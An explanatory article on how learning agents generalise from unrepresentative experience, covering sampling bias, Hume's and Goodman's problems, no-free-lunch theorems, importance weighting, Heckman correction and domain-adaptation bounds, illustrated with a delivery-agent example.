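# Inductive generalisation from unrepresentative experience in learning agents

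## What is inductive generalisation, and how does an agent come by its evidence?

Inductive generalisation is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, someone who has eaten ten sour apples from a tree might expect the eleventh to be sour, and a pollster might interview a thousand voters to forecast an election. The observed cases are the sample, and the target population is the whole set of cases that the conclusion is about. The simplest inductive generalisation starts from the premise that a proportion Q of the sample has some property and concludes that roughly a proportion Q of the target population has it too. Unlike a valid deduction, this inference can have true premises and a false conclusion. How often that happens depends a good deal on how the sample came about.

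Textbook treatments usually begin with a random sample, in which every member of the population has the same chance of selection. Learning agents rarely have one. Their goals, past choices, designers and effects on their surroundings all influence what they observe, and therefore what they generalise from. Survey statisticians and psychologists of learning have long studied this problem. It has become more pressing in artificial intelligence, where Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicted a generation of agents that learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human-produced text and examples.

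### Agents and their experience

An agent is anything that repeatedly chooses an action in some environment and then observes what follows. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error, though psychologists apply the same vocabulary to people and rats. In the basic cycle that Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent updates its internal state after each observation, before choosing its next action. A reward is a number that measures how well things have gone by the standard of the agent's task. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed.

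Training is the period in which experience shapes the agent's policy. Deployment is the agent's use in the setting it was built for. The two can overlap, since some agents keep learning during deployment. Exploration means choosing an action for what the agent may learn from it, even though another currently looks better, as when a commuter tries an unfamiliar road on a quiet morning.

The policy matters for induction because it helps to determine the data. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, write out the probability of an agent's whole history as a product. For situations s, actions a and rewards r, with one set of factors for each time step t, it is:

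P(history) = ∏ₜ P(sₜ | past) × π(aₜ | past, sₜ) × P(rₜ | past, sₜ, aₜ)

The environment fixes the factors marked P, and the policy fixes the factor marked π. Two agents with different policies will therefore collect different data in the same world. If a policy gives an action zero probability, the history will contain nothing about what that action would have led to.

### Random error and sampling bias

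For example, a delivery agent might use its records to estimate how often it arrives on time across a region. It is on time for 90% of city jobs and 50% of rural jobs. Half of all jobs in the region are rural, so its true on-time rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. But 90% of the jobs in its records are city jobs, so the average of those records will tend towards 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. This is 16 percentage points too high, even though every record is accurate and the agent has counted correctly.

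Part of the error in any such estimate is random and comes from which jobs happened to enter the record. Another hundred jobs gathered in the same way might give 83% or 90%. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion and n the number of records, is the usual measure of this random error, and it shrinks as records accumulate. Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the cases observed and the target population, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

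| Records | Expected estimate | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 3.5 points | 79% to 93% | 16 points |
| 1,000 | 86% | 1.1 points | 84% to 88% | 16 points |
| 10,000 | 86% | 0.35 points | 85.3% to 86.7% | 16 points |

At 100 records, the true figure of 70% is between four and five standard errors below the agent's estimate. At 10,000 records, it is about 46 standard errors below, so more data has made the agent more confident in a false figure. With either number of records, the agent's estimate is off by as much as an estimate from a random sample of about eight jobs would be on average.

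Real surveys have had errors this large. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official count of first COVID-19 vaccinations among American adults. The largest gathered about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. By May 2021 it overstated uptake by 17 percentage points, with margins of error too small to see on a graph, and for part of that spring it was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. A survey of about 1,000 people per round, which recruited by post and lent tablets to those without internet access, was off by 4.2 points. Part of the difference arose because the Facebook survey under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points, and they were less likely to have had the vaccine.

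To take such errors apart, Bradley and colleagues use an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the property in the population, and ρ is the correlation across the population between being in the sample and having the property. In a random sample ρ is zero on average. Even a small ρ can cause a large error. If the delivery agent has records of 10,000 out of a million jobs, a ρ of 0.035 produces the entire 16-point error, because the middle term multiplies it by about ten.

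Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied the identity to a 60,000-person survey taken around the 2024 US presidential election. The 4,222 respondents in Texas gave no more information about Donald Trump's share of the vote than about 19 randomly chosen respondents would have, while the 88 in Wyoming gave as much as about 17. Part of this shortfall reflects respondents who never voted, but a smaller correlation of −0.003 remained after Chooi adjusted for turnout. Trump's voters were still under-represented even though the survey organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race.

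### Inductive bias

"Bias" has a separate meaning in the term "inductive bias", which is a learner's built-in preference for some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose that every rural job in the delivery agent's records involved an unpaved road, and no city job did. "Rural jobs run late" and "jobs on unpaved roads run late" then fit the records equally well, but they lead to different predictions for a farm at the end of a new tarmac road. Which prediction the agent makes depends on its inductive bias, because the records support both hypotheses equally.

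To generalise, a learner must prefer some generalisations to others that fit its evidence equally well. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, trace this argument to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples. Without such a basis, a learner could repeat the cases it had seen but could not make predictions about new ones. The bias may be a preference for simple rules or, in models that fit their training data perfectly, for the smoothest function that does so (*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, 2026). It may also be part of the system's design. The convolutional networks common in image recognition are designed on the assumption that neighbouring parts of a picture belong together. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) uses this example to show that an inductive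 bias need not be a defect.

The argument shows that a learner needs some inductive bias, but it does not justify any particular one. Waters and Honenberger point out that among all the generalisations consistent with a set of examples, at least one is wrong about every new case. The choice of bias matters more when the sample is skewed, because the missing cases (here, rural jobs on paved roads) are often the ones that would have distinguished the competing rules.

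### How goals supply premises

An inductive argument needs premises, and an agent's premises are whatever it has observed and kept. Goals have a large say in both.

An agent's goals influence what it tries. According to Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, people choose mostly to get good outcomes and only secondarily to find things out. Since people usually see an option's outcome only when someone picks it, they end up well informed about the options they like and badly informed about the rest. One consequence is the hot stove effect, in which an agent keeps underestimating an option because poor early results led it to sample that option less. A delivery agent with a punctuality target will take city jobs when it can, so its records will be mostly of city jobs.

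Goals also affect what an agent notices. Someone crossing a busy road needs to know where the crossing is and whether the signal is green, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road needs to know which approaching cars are taxis and whether they are free. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), who give this example in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that agents categorise experiences by how well they serve the current goal. A hungry rat can treat two routes through a maze as the same if both are equally likely to lead to food, but the difference between them may matter when the rat is thirsty. The proposal is theoretical, but experiments support the narrower claim that goals affect attention. In *The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations*, people learned nothing about icons they didn't need to attend to for their task, even though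 those icons accompanied the reward as often as the ones they did learn about.

An agent's goals also affect what it records. An agent whose operators judge it on punctuality will log arrival times but may never log the road surface. It then can't find out later whether the paved rural roads were fine all along, even if all its premises are true.

### Routes to skewed experience

Goals are only part of the story. An agent's experience can come to differ from its target population in several ways, and a single agent may be subject to all of them:

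- Designers choose the training data. Of the 78 driving datasets covered by the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), only 5 state that they include rural areas.
- The agent chooses its actions and sees only what those actions bring. Vanlooy and colleagues give the example of a guest at a social event who talks to the people who look friendly and never learns what the others are like.
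- The agent's actions change the world it observes. Gazi and colleagues discuss phone apps that send health prompts: poor prompting can drive a user to delete the app, and from then on the app learns only from those who stayed.
- Failures or fatal outcomes leave no record. Logs of ordinary driving contain almost no crashes, partly because the people at the wheel brake or swerve in time.
- Summaries discard detail. When an AI system condenses its notes to save space, exact numbers and exceptions to rules are the first things to go, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026).

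*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gives an example of what can happen when training data lacks failures. A driving world model is a program that takes a camera image and a planned path and generates video of what would happen next, so that a car can compare plans before acting. The researchers took 100 scenes from real accidents and had several models continue each scene from shortly before the impact. Two existing models often generated a future with no collision. A new model, trained on a mix of routine driving and accident videos, anticipated the collisions more faithfully, and its rate of false collisions in routine driving stayed relatively low. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because the new model's training also put extra weight on the parts of the image that other road users occupied. Still, the older models' errors are what one would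 expect from training on logs in which danger is followed by a safe ending.

Developers sometimes create the same gap on purpose. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that operate computers by typed commands, notes that keeping only successful runs in the training data can remove the failed installations and dead ends from which an agent might have learned to diagnose a fault and recover.

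Whoever summarises a record has to decide what will matter before the later questions arrive, as *KVMem* (2026) points out in its discussion of AI agents' working notes. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) cites a case in which cutting a system's notes from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122 in one step lowered its accuracy on a task from 66.7% to 57.1%, which was worse than giving it no notes at all. *KVMem* also argues more generally that two different histories can produce the same summary, which then can't be used to tell them apart. For example, "on time for 86% of 10,000 jobs" is a true summary of the delivery agent's records, but it could also describe an agent that was just as punctual in the country as in the city. An agent that learned that half of all jobs are rural could use this to correct its estimate only if it had kept separate records for the two kinds of job.

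## Can generalising from experience be justified without assumptions?

Even an agent with complete and accurate records of its experience has to generalise to cases it hasn't seen. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what could justify this step, and in the 1990s computer scientists restated part of the argument as theorems. Every well-known attempt to show that the step is likely to lead to true conclusions relies on some assumption, though some assumptions are much weaker than others.

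### Hume's problem

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). His example is bread. Bread of a certain appearance has nourished us so far, so we expect the next similar loaf to nourish us too. This expectation presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume considers two kinds of argument for the principle:

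- Pure reasoning can rule out only what is contradictory, and there is no contradiction in the course of nature changing. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt.
- Experience shows that the future has resembled the past up to now. To conclude that it will go on doing so is itself an induction, so the argument relies on the principle it is meant to support. Hume describes this as "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question".

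Hume argued that no chain of reasoning supports induction. He thought that people do it out of habit, and he did not advise anyone to give it up. In practice, he had no complaint about the habit himself.

Some philosophers accept a circular justification of induction. As Henderson explains, the argument "induction has worked, so it will work" relies on the rule it is meant to justify, but does not include its conclusion among its premises. On some views, a reliable rule gives justified beliefs even if no one can prove that it is reliable. But bad rules can be defended in the same way. Someone who expects every pattern to reverse could argue that this rule has failed so far and will therefore succeed next time.

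### Goodman's problem

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that even if we assume patterns continue, we still don't know which ones will. He invented the word "grue" to show this. An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims predict different colours for an emerald first examined in 2101.

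The date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on the vocabulary we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" with a date, as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise. *The Uniformity Principle* alone does not determine which vocabulary we should use. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that we choose the respects in which the future should resemble the past before we do any induction, and that induction cannot justify this choice.

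Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a numerical version. The inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round after 18, as on a clock. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Two rules that fit are:

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The added product is zero at each of the three observed inputs, so the rules agree there. But at 0, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they split equally among the 19 possible answers at 0. The delivery agent faces a more ordinary version of this problem when it chooses between "rural jobs run late" and "jobs on unpaved roads run late."

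### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, make a related point about learning algorithms. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a simple example. Each morning you get a bowl of oatmeal, and before eating it you predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the previous days' results. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction rule must give a prediction for seven situations: on the first morning, after T or N, and after TT, TN, NT or NN. So there are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules.

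Two of these rules, "repeat" and "reverse", predict T on the first day. After that, "repeat" predicts whatever happened the day before, and "reverse" predicts the opposite.

| History | Errors of the repeat rule | Errors of the reverse rule |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Whatever a rule predicts on a given day, one outcome makes it right and the other makes it wrong, so each possible sequence of right and wrong predictions comes from exactly one history. Each of the 128 rules therefore has an error rate of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error rate of 1/2, which is no better than tossing a coin.

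### Why the weighting matters

That last step depends on giving every history the same weight. TTT and TTN are then equally likely, so after two tasty breakfasts the chance of a third is still 1/2, and after a hundred the chance of another would also be 1/2. Equal weighting amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future, which is why no rule can learn in such a world.

The results change if the histories are weighted differently. Suppose that the oatmeal has some fixed chance of being tasty each day, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. Then TTT and NNN each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six histories each have a probability of 1/12. The expected error of the repeat rule falls to 7/18 (39%), while that of the reverse rule rises to 11/18 (61%). After two tasty breakfasts, the chance of a third is now 3/4.

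Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that equal weighting is a mathematical tool in the theorems, not a claim about the world. He adds that averaging over all possible weightings gives a similar result: loosely speaking, as many of them favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this raises the same question again, since one can equally ask why all weightings should count the same. They think Wolpert, not his critics, needs to defend that choice.

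A weaker result holds without any weighting. No rule is best everywhere, because every rule that uses only data does badly in some situation where another rule does well. In the table, the repeat rule is wrong every day in the history NTN, while the reverse rule is wrong only once.

Learning from experience which rules tend to work does not remove the need for assumptions. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to whole problems. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, those already solved carry no information about the next. They also apply the argument to evolution. Suppose each creature in a vast population is born with one of the possible functions on the numbers 0 to 18, and every function is equally common. Each day tests one number, and only creatures whose function returns that same number survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets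 those three right, but only one in 19 will survive a test on a fourth number, the same rate as chance. Selection helps with new inputs only if the starting population already favours some functions over others.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every rule needs a bias but argue that standard learning algorithms can still be justified. In their view, many of these algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules that the user thinks worth considering. One common algorithm picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. Learning theory shows that, given enough data, this algorithm will end up close to the best candidate in the set, while one that picks the candidate with the most errors will end up close to the worst, so it would be odd to call the two equally justified.

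This is a good answer to the claim that all algorithms are equally good, but it doesn't answer Hume. Someone still has to justify the model, probably with an earlier induction that also had assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that the question of an absolute justification goes back to the original problem of induction. They also note that it is hard to separate the method from the model in deep learning, where nobody writes down a short list of candidates.

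Another condition matters more for agents. The guarantees assume that the cases are independent draws from one fixed source and that new cases come from the same source. A delivery agent whose records are 90% city jobs can expect its chosen rule to do well on further jobs in the same mixture, but the guarantee does not cover a region where half the jobs are rural.

### A universal preference for simplicity

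Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for one bias that would suit all problems of interest. They measure the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can produce a million ones, while a million coin tosses need one about a million bits long. They prove that if problems that are simpler in this sense are more likely, some algorithm does better than chance on average. They call this result "extremely weak", but they have a stronger one for an algorithm that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its data. Suppose that the true rule takes 5,000 bits to describe, and that the algorithm is given the answers for a million cases chosen at random from a much larger and easily described set. It will get at most roughly 1% of the remaining cases wrong.

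Goodman's problem returns here, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with "grue" built in makes "all emeralds are grue" the shorter hypothesis. Changing the language shifts all complexities by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for very long strings but can reverse the ranking for short ones. The choice of language is therefore part of the inductive bias, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out. (A later section covers how badly a universal prior can go wrong.)

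Ebtekar and colleagues, who include Hutter, now drop the idea of absolute simplicity. They favour whatever a learner can reach with a short program, given all the information it already has. They prove that another predictor can do much better than this method only if its code already contains information about the data that the learner lacks. The result guarantees only that no realistic alternative would be much more accurate, not that the predictions will be accurate. The ideal method cannot be computed, so practical systems can at best approximate it.

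In the experiments in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), neural networks did better than chance when the function to be learned was simple. Averaged over all possible functions, however, a preference for simplicity brings no gain. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) similarly argues that transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, do well because their biases fit the problems people care about. The success of neural networks is evidence that the world contains many simple patterns, but expecting this to remain true is another induction.

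### Meta-induction

In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz instead argues that, whatever the world is like, we can predict nearly as well in the long run as the best method available to us. He does not try to show that induction will succeed. His meta-inductivist tracks the record of every available prediction method and gives more weight to those that have done better. If a clairvoyant really could foresee events, the meta-inductivist would soon follow the clairvoyant's predictions.

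Ebtekar and colleagues derive a mathematical guarantee whose proof assumes nothing about the sequence of outcomes. Forecasters receive a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits when they gave probability p to the outcome that occurs. If a forecaster starts with equal weights on 16 methods and updates the weights according to each method's success, their total penalty is at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits more than that of the best method. Over 1,000 days, that is at most 0.004 bits a day on average.

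Wolpert accepts that such guarantees exist but denies that they solve Hume's problem. The meta-inductivist is still wrong half the time when all sequences are weighted equally, like everyone else. The two results are compatible because the guarantee compares methods within each sequence. One method can beat another by a lot in a few sequences, lose by a little in many, and still have the same average. Wolpert says that such an advantage is no reason to prefer a method under the usual Bayesian decision theory. He also objects to Schurz's preference for treating all frequencies as equally likely, as in the 3/4 calculation above, because statistical physics has had great success with equal weights on individual patterns. But that success is evidence from experience, so we can't use it to choose which weights to start with.

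Schurz's argument seems to give a reason to prefer meta-induction to methods that lack its guarantee, but not to expect its predictions to be true. The argument also requires the learner to see how each method would have done. This is easy when predicting breakfast, since the oatmeal arrives whatever anyone predicted. But a delivery agent that turns down a rural job never finds out whether the method that recommended the job was right.

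### Local facts

The philosopher John Norton argues that Hume's problem arises only if induction follows universal rules, and that induction has no such rules. In his view, each induction is justified by facts about its particular subject. For example, the melting point of one sample of a chemical element is good evidence about other samples, because samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature. The melting point of one lump of wax is much weaker evidence about other waxes, because waxes are mixtures of varying composition. The two arguments have the same form, so one is better than the other only because of the facts about elements and waxes.

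Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a related logical point from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Even if every induction needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that every induction needs the same one. This removes the circle in Hume's argument, but it may leave a regress, since we know the fact about elements by induction too, and that induction needed its own facts. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds such a regress less troubling than a single untestable assumption about the whole of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter, but they agree that the local view is closer to how real inquiries go, since people check specific assumptions but not whether nature is uniform.

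### The sampling assumption

One of those specific assumptions is about how the sample was drawn. Its importance is clearest in an argument by the philosophers Donald Williams and David Stove, who tried to justify induction by counting samples. They argued that most large samples closely match their population, so the sample in hand probably does too. The counting is correct. If 70% of all jobs in the delivery agent's region are on time, about 98% of the possible samples of 100 jobs have an on-time rate within 10 percentage points of that. Critics reply that this helps only if every possible sample was equally likely to be drawn. According to Henderson, the last step also has a gap, because even if most samples match their population, we need a prior to say how probable a match is once we have seen a particular result.

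Defenders of the argument say that we needn't know that a sample is random, as long as we have no reason to think it isn't. But a learning agent often has such a reason. For example, an agent that prefers city jobs can tell from its own policy that some samples were far more likely than others, so it can't use the argument even on the defenders' terms.

A preference for simplicity does not remove the need for this assumption. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, a learner must label the 16 four-digit strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong about all eight remaining strings. If coin tosses decide which strings the learner sees, it will very likely find the true rule. The true rule and the learner's bias are the same in both situations,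 so the different results come from how the strings were selected. Lattimore and Hutter add that with so few strings the choice of programming language still matters, and that the example works more reliably with over a thousand.

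## When is a conclusion from a skewed sample still sound?

When chance alone decides which cases a learner sees, the learner can calculate how far wrong it is likely to be. Suppose that n cases come independently from the target population, and that each outcome is a number between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's bound, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits the probability that the sample average p̂ differs from the population average p by t or more:

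P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is about 0.043 when n = 1,000. So with 95% confidence, an estimate from 1,000 random jobs is within 4.3 percentage points of the true on-time rate, whatever that rate is and however large the region. A learner that uses the same records to choose among many rules needs a wider margin, because one of the rules may look good by luck. For 1,000 rules, a margin of 7.3 points holds for all of them at once.

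The bound assumes that the cases are independent and that they come from the target population. An agent that chooses its own data usually breaks both assumptions, but the lack of independence is the smaller problem. If the delivery agent picks each job in light of how earlier jobs went, the related Azuma–Hoeffding inequality still applies. It concerns the difference between each outcome and the chosen job's probability of success, given everything that had happened before. The expected difference is zero under any policy, and over 1,000 jobs the same margin of 4.3 points applies to the average difference. The agent's on-time record will therefore be close to the average probability of success of the jobs it chose. For an agent that takes 90% city jobs, that average is 86%, while the rate for the region is 70%.

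### Importance weighting

An agent can sometimes correct for its choices afterwards. In covariate shift, the mix of cases differs between the records and the target population, but the relation between a case's features (its covariates) and its outcome stays the same. For the delivery agent, where the covariate is whether a job is rural or in the city, the relation stays the same if the rural jobs in its records are on time as often as rural jobs in general, and likewise for city jobs.

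The usual remedy is importance weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of case that the records under-represent:

weight = share of the target population ÷ share of the records

A city job gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and a rural job gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. With 1,000 records in the expected proportions, the calculation is:

| Job type | Records | On time | Weight | Weighted records | Weighted on time |
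|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 900 | 810 | 0.556 | 500 | 450 |
| Rural | 100 | 50 | 5 | 500 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | | 1,000 | 700 |

The weighted rate is 70%, which is correct. But weighting costs precision, because a few records now count for a lot. A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of random records that would give an equally precise estimate:

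(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25) ≈ 360

Nearly all of the remaining random error comes from the 100 rural jobs. Another 900 city jobs would lower the standard error only from 2.55 to 2.52 points, while another 100 rural jobs would lower it to 1.84. The cost rises quickly as rural jobs become rarer in the records:

| Rural share of 1,000 records | Weight of a rural job | Effective sample size |
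|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 360 |
| 1% | 50 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 4 |

One way to reduce the random error caused by large weights is clipping, which caps the largest ones. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) includes clipping among its methods and proves that a larger average squared weight means a smaller effective sample size. If the delivery agent capped the rural weight at 2, its effective sample size would rise to about 720, but its estimate would move to 79% because clipping brings back some of the sampling bias.

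Weighting by irrelevant features also wastes data. Suppose half of all parcels in the region have a paper label, but 90% of those in the agent's records do, and labels have nothing to do with punctuality or job type. Weighting by label as well as job type would cut the effective sample size from 360 to about 130 and leave the expected estimate at 70%. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning a shorter description of each case that keeps what predicts the outcome, and weighting by that description alone. This method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets. The risk is that the learned description omits something relevant, such as job type. The remaining features would then relate to punctuality differently in the records than in the region.

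Some learners don't need weights. An agent that fits a single on-time rate to all jobs needs them to get 70%, but one that estimates separate rates for city and rural jobs will get 90% and 50% without them. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, presents a general theorem by Ge and colleagues, which shows that ordinary unweighted fitting copes with covariate shift if the model includes the true relation between cases and outcomes and the records are informative enough about every part of it. The rural estimate is still based on only 100 records.

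### Overlap

If the agent has never taken a rural job, it has no rural records to weight. Let r be the unknown on-time rate of rural jobs. The on-time rate for the region is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × r. Since r could be anything from 0 to 1, the regional rate could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. This range already takes the city rate as exact, so more city jobs cannot narrow it.

Importance weighting requires overlap, which means that every kind of case in the target population has some chance of being observed. As the table above suggests, a very small chance may be of little practical use. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the research also assumes either that the weights stay below some fixed limit or that the learner knows them exactly.

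An agent can narrow the range by adding an assumption. For example, if it assumes that rural jobs are on time no more often than city jobs, the upper end falls from 95% to 90%. But the agent cannot test that assumption with records of city jobs.

Overlap becomes harder to achieve as descriptions include more features. Twenty yes-or-no features distinguish more than a million kinds of job, so 10,000 records cover less than 1% of them. The agent then has to rely on its inductive bias to treat some kinds as alike. Some machine-learning systems do this by learning a description in which the training cases and the target cases look the same. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that such a description may discard information the learner needs to predict the outcome.

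### Changed relations and unrecorded causes

Weights correct the mix of cases, but they do not help if outcomes change for the same kind of case. If a bridge closes and the on-time rate of rural jobs falls from 50% to 30%, the rate for the region falls to 60%, but the weighted estimate from the old records is still 70%.

Weighting also fails when an unrecorded factor affected both which cases the agent saw and how they turned out. Suppose half of all rural jobs fall on days with clear roads, when 70% are on time, and half on days with bad roads, when 30% are. The overall rural rate is 50%, as before. But a dispatcher who has seen the forecast gives the agent 90% of its rural jobs on clear days, and the agent does not log road conditions. The on-time rate in its rural records will tend to be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. Weighting by job type then gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 78%, eight points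 too high. An agent that had logged road conditions could have weighted by those as well and recovered 70%.

The economist James Heckman published a well-known method for this problem in 1979. A standard application is to wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs, although the reasons why people take jobs may be related to what they could earn. The method models the selection as well as the outcome. For deliveries, let y be the number of minutes to spare on arrival:

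y = βx + u

the agent takes the job if γz + v > 0

Here x and z are recorded features of the job, and u and v stand for everything unrecorded. Assume that u and v have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that their standard deviations are σ and 1. Among the jobs that the agent took, the average is then:

average y = βx + ρσ × φ(γz)/Φ(γz)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. The last term is the bias from selection. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 10 minutes, an agent that takes half of the jobs of some kind will overestimate its time to spare on such jobs by about 4 minutes. If it takes only a tenth of them, the error is nearly 9 minutes.

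Heckman's method estimates γ by comparing the jobs taken with those turned down. It then calculates the ratio φ/Φ for each job taken and includes it as an extra variable when estimating β. The agent therefore needs a record of the jobs it turned down, though not of how they would have gone. The correction depends on the assumed normal distribution, and it is fragile unless some recorded feature affects selection but not the outcome. (The next section discusses when a reasoner may ignore selection altogether.)

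### Bounds on error after a shift

Importance weighting requires the relation between cases and outcomes to stay the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that allows the relation to change. It applies to any rule h that a learner might choose from a given set of rules, each of which makes a yes-or-no prediction:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

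- The source error is how often h is wrong about cases like those in the records.
- The divergence d measures how much the two populations differ in ways that matter to the learner's set of rules. Any two rules disagree about some proportion of the records and some proportion of the target population. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these proportions for any pair of rules.
- The term λ is the lowest total error, adding the source and target errors together, that any single rule in the set achieves. If λ is large, no rule in the set does well on both populations, and success on the records is a poor guide to success elsewhere.

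Suppose city jobs are always on time, rural jobs are always late, and the learner considers every rule that depends only on the job type. The rule "always on time" is wrong about 10% of the records. Two rules that disagree only about rural jobs disagree on 10% of the records and 50% of the region's jobs, so ½d is the difference, 0.4. λ is zero because the rule "city jobs are on time and rural jobs are late" is never wrong. The bound on the target error of "always on time" is therefore 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5, which equals the rule's actual error rate in the region.

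The bound can also be very loose. With the original on-time rates of 90% and 50%, predicting "always on time" is wrong for 30% of the region's jobs, but the bound is 0.14 + 0.4 + 0.44 = 98%. Most of the gap comes from λ, which includes the unpredictable part of the outcomes in both populations.

An agent can estimate the divergence without knowing any outcomes in the target population. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, and the more errors the best classifier makes, the smaller the divergence. In the delivery example, the best rule assigns rural jobs to the region and city jobs to the records. It misclassifies 10% of the records and 50% of the region's jobs. These error rates add up to 0.6, so the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8, as before. When the learner has only samples of each population, the bound has another term for random error,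 which shrinks as the samples grow.

But λ includes an error rate in the target population, so the agent cannot estimate it from a list of jobs without their outcomes. If the agent obtains a few outcomes from that population, it can combine them with its old records. Ben-David and colleagues show how to weight each source, given their sizes and the divergence. The best weighting gives a bound at least as tight as the one from the target data alone.

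### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learning method can, in general, do without either a small divergence or a small λ, even under covariate shift, which makes the bound more important. The proof is for a learner that sees cases with outcomes from the source population and cases without outcomes from the target population.

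| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee learning? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |

When the assumptions aren't enough to make a conclusion from a skewed sample sound, the failure can be severe. For any learning method and any amount of data, there is a situation that fits those assumptions but gives the method at least a 50% chance of being wrong about at least half of the target cases.

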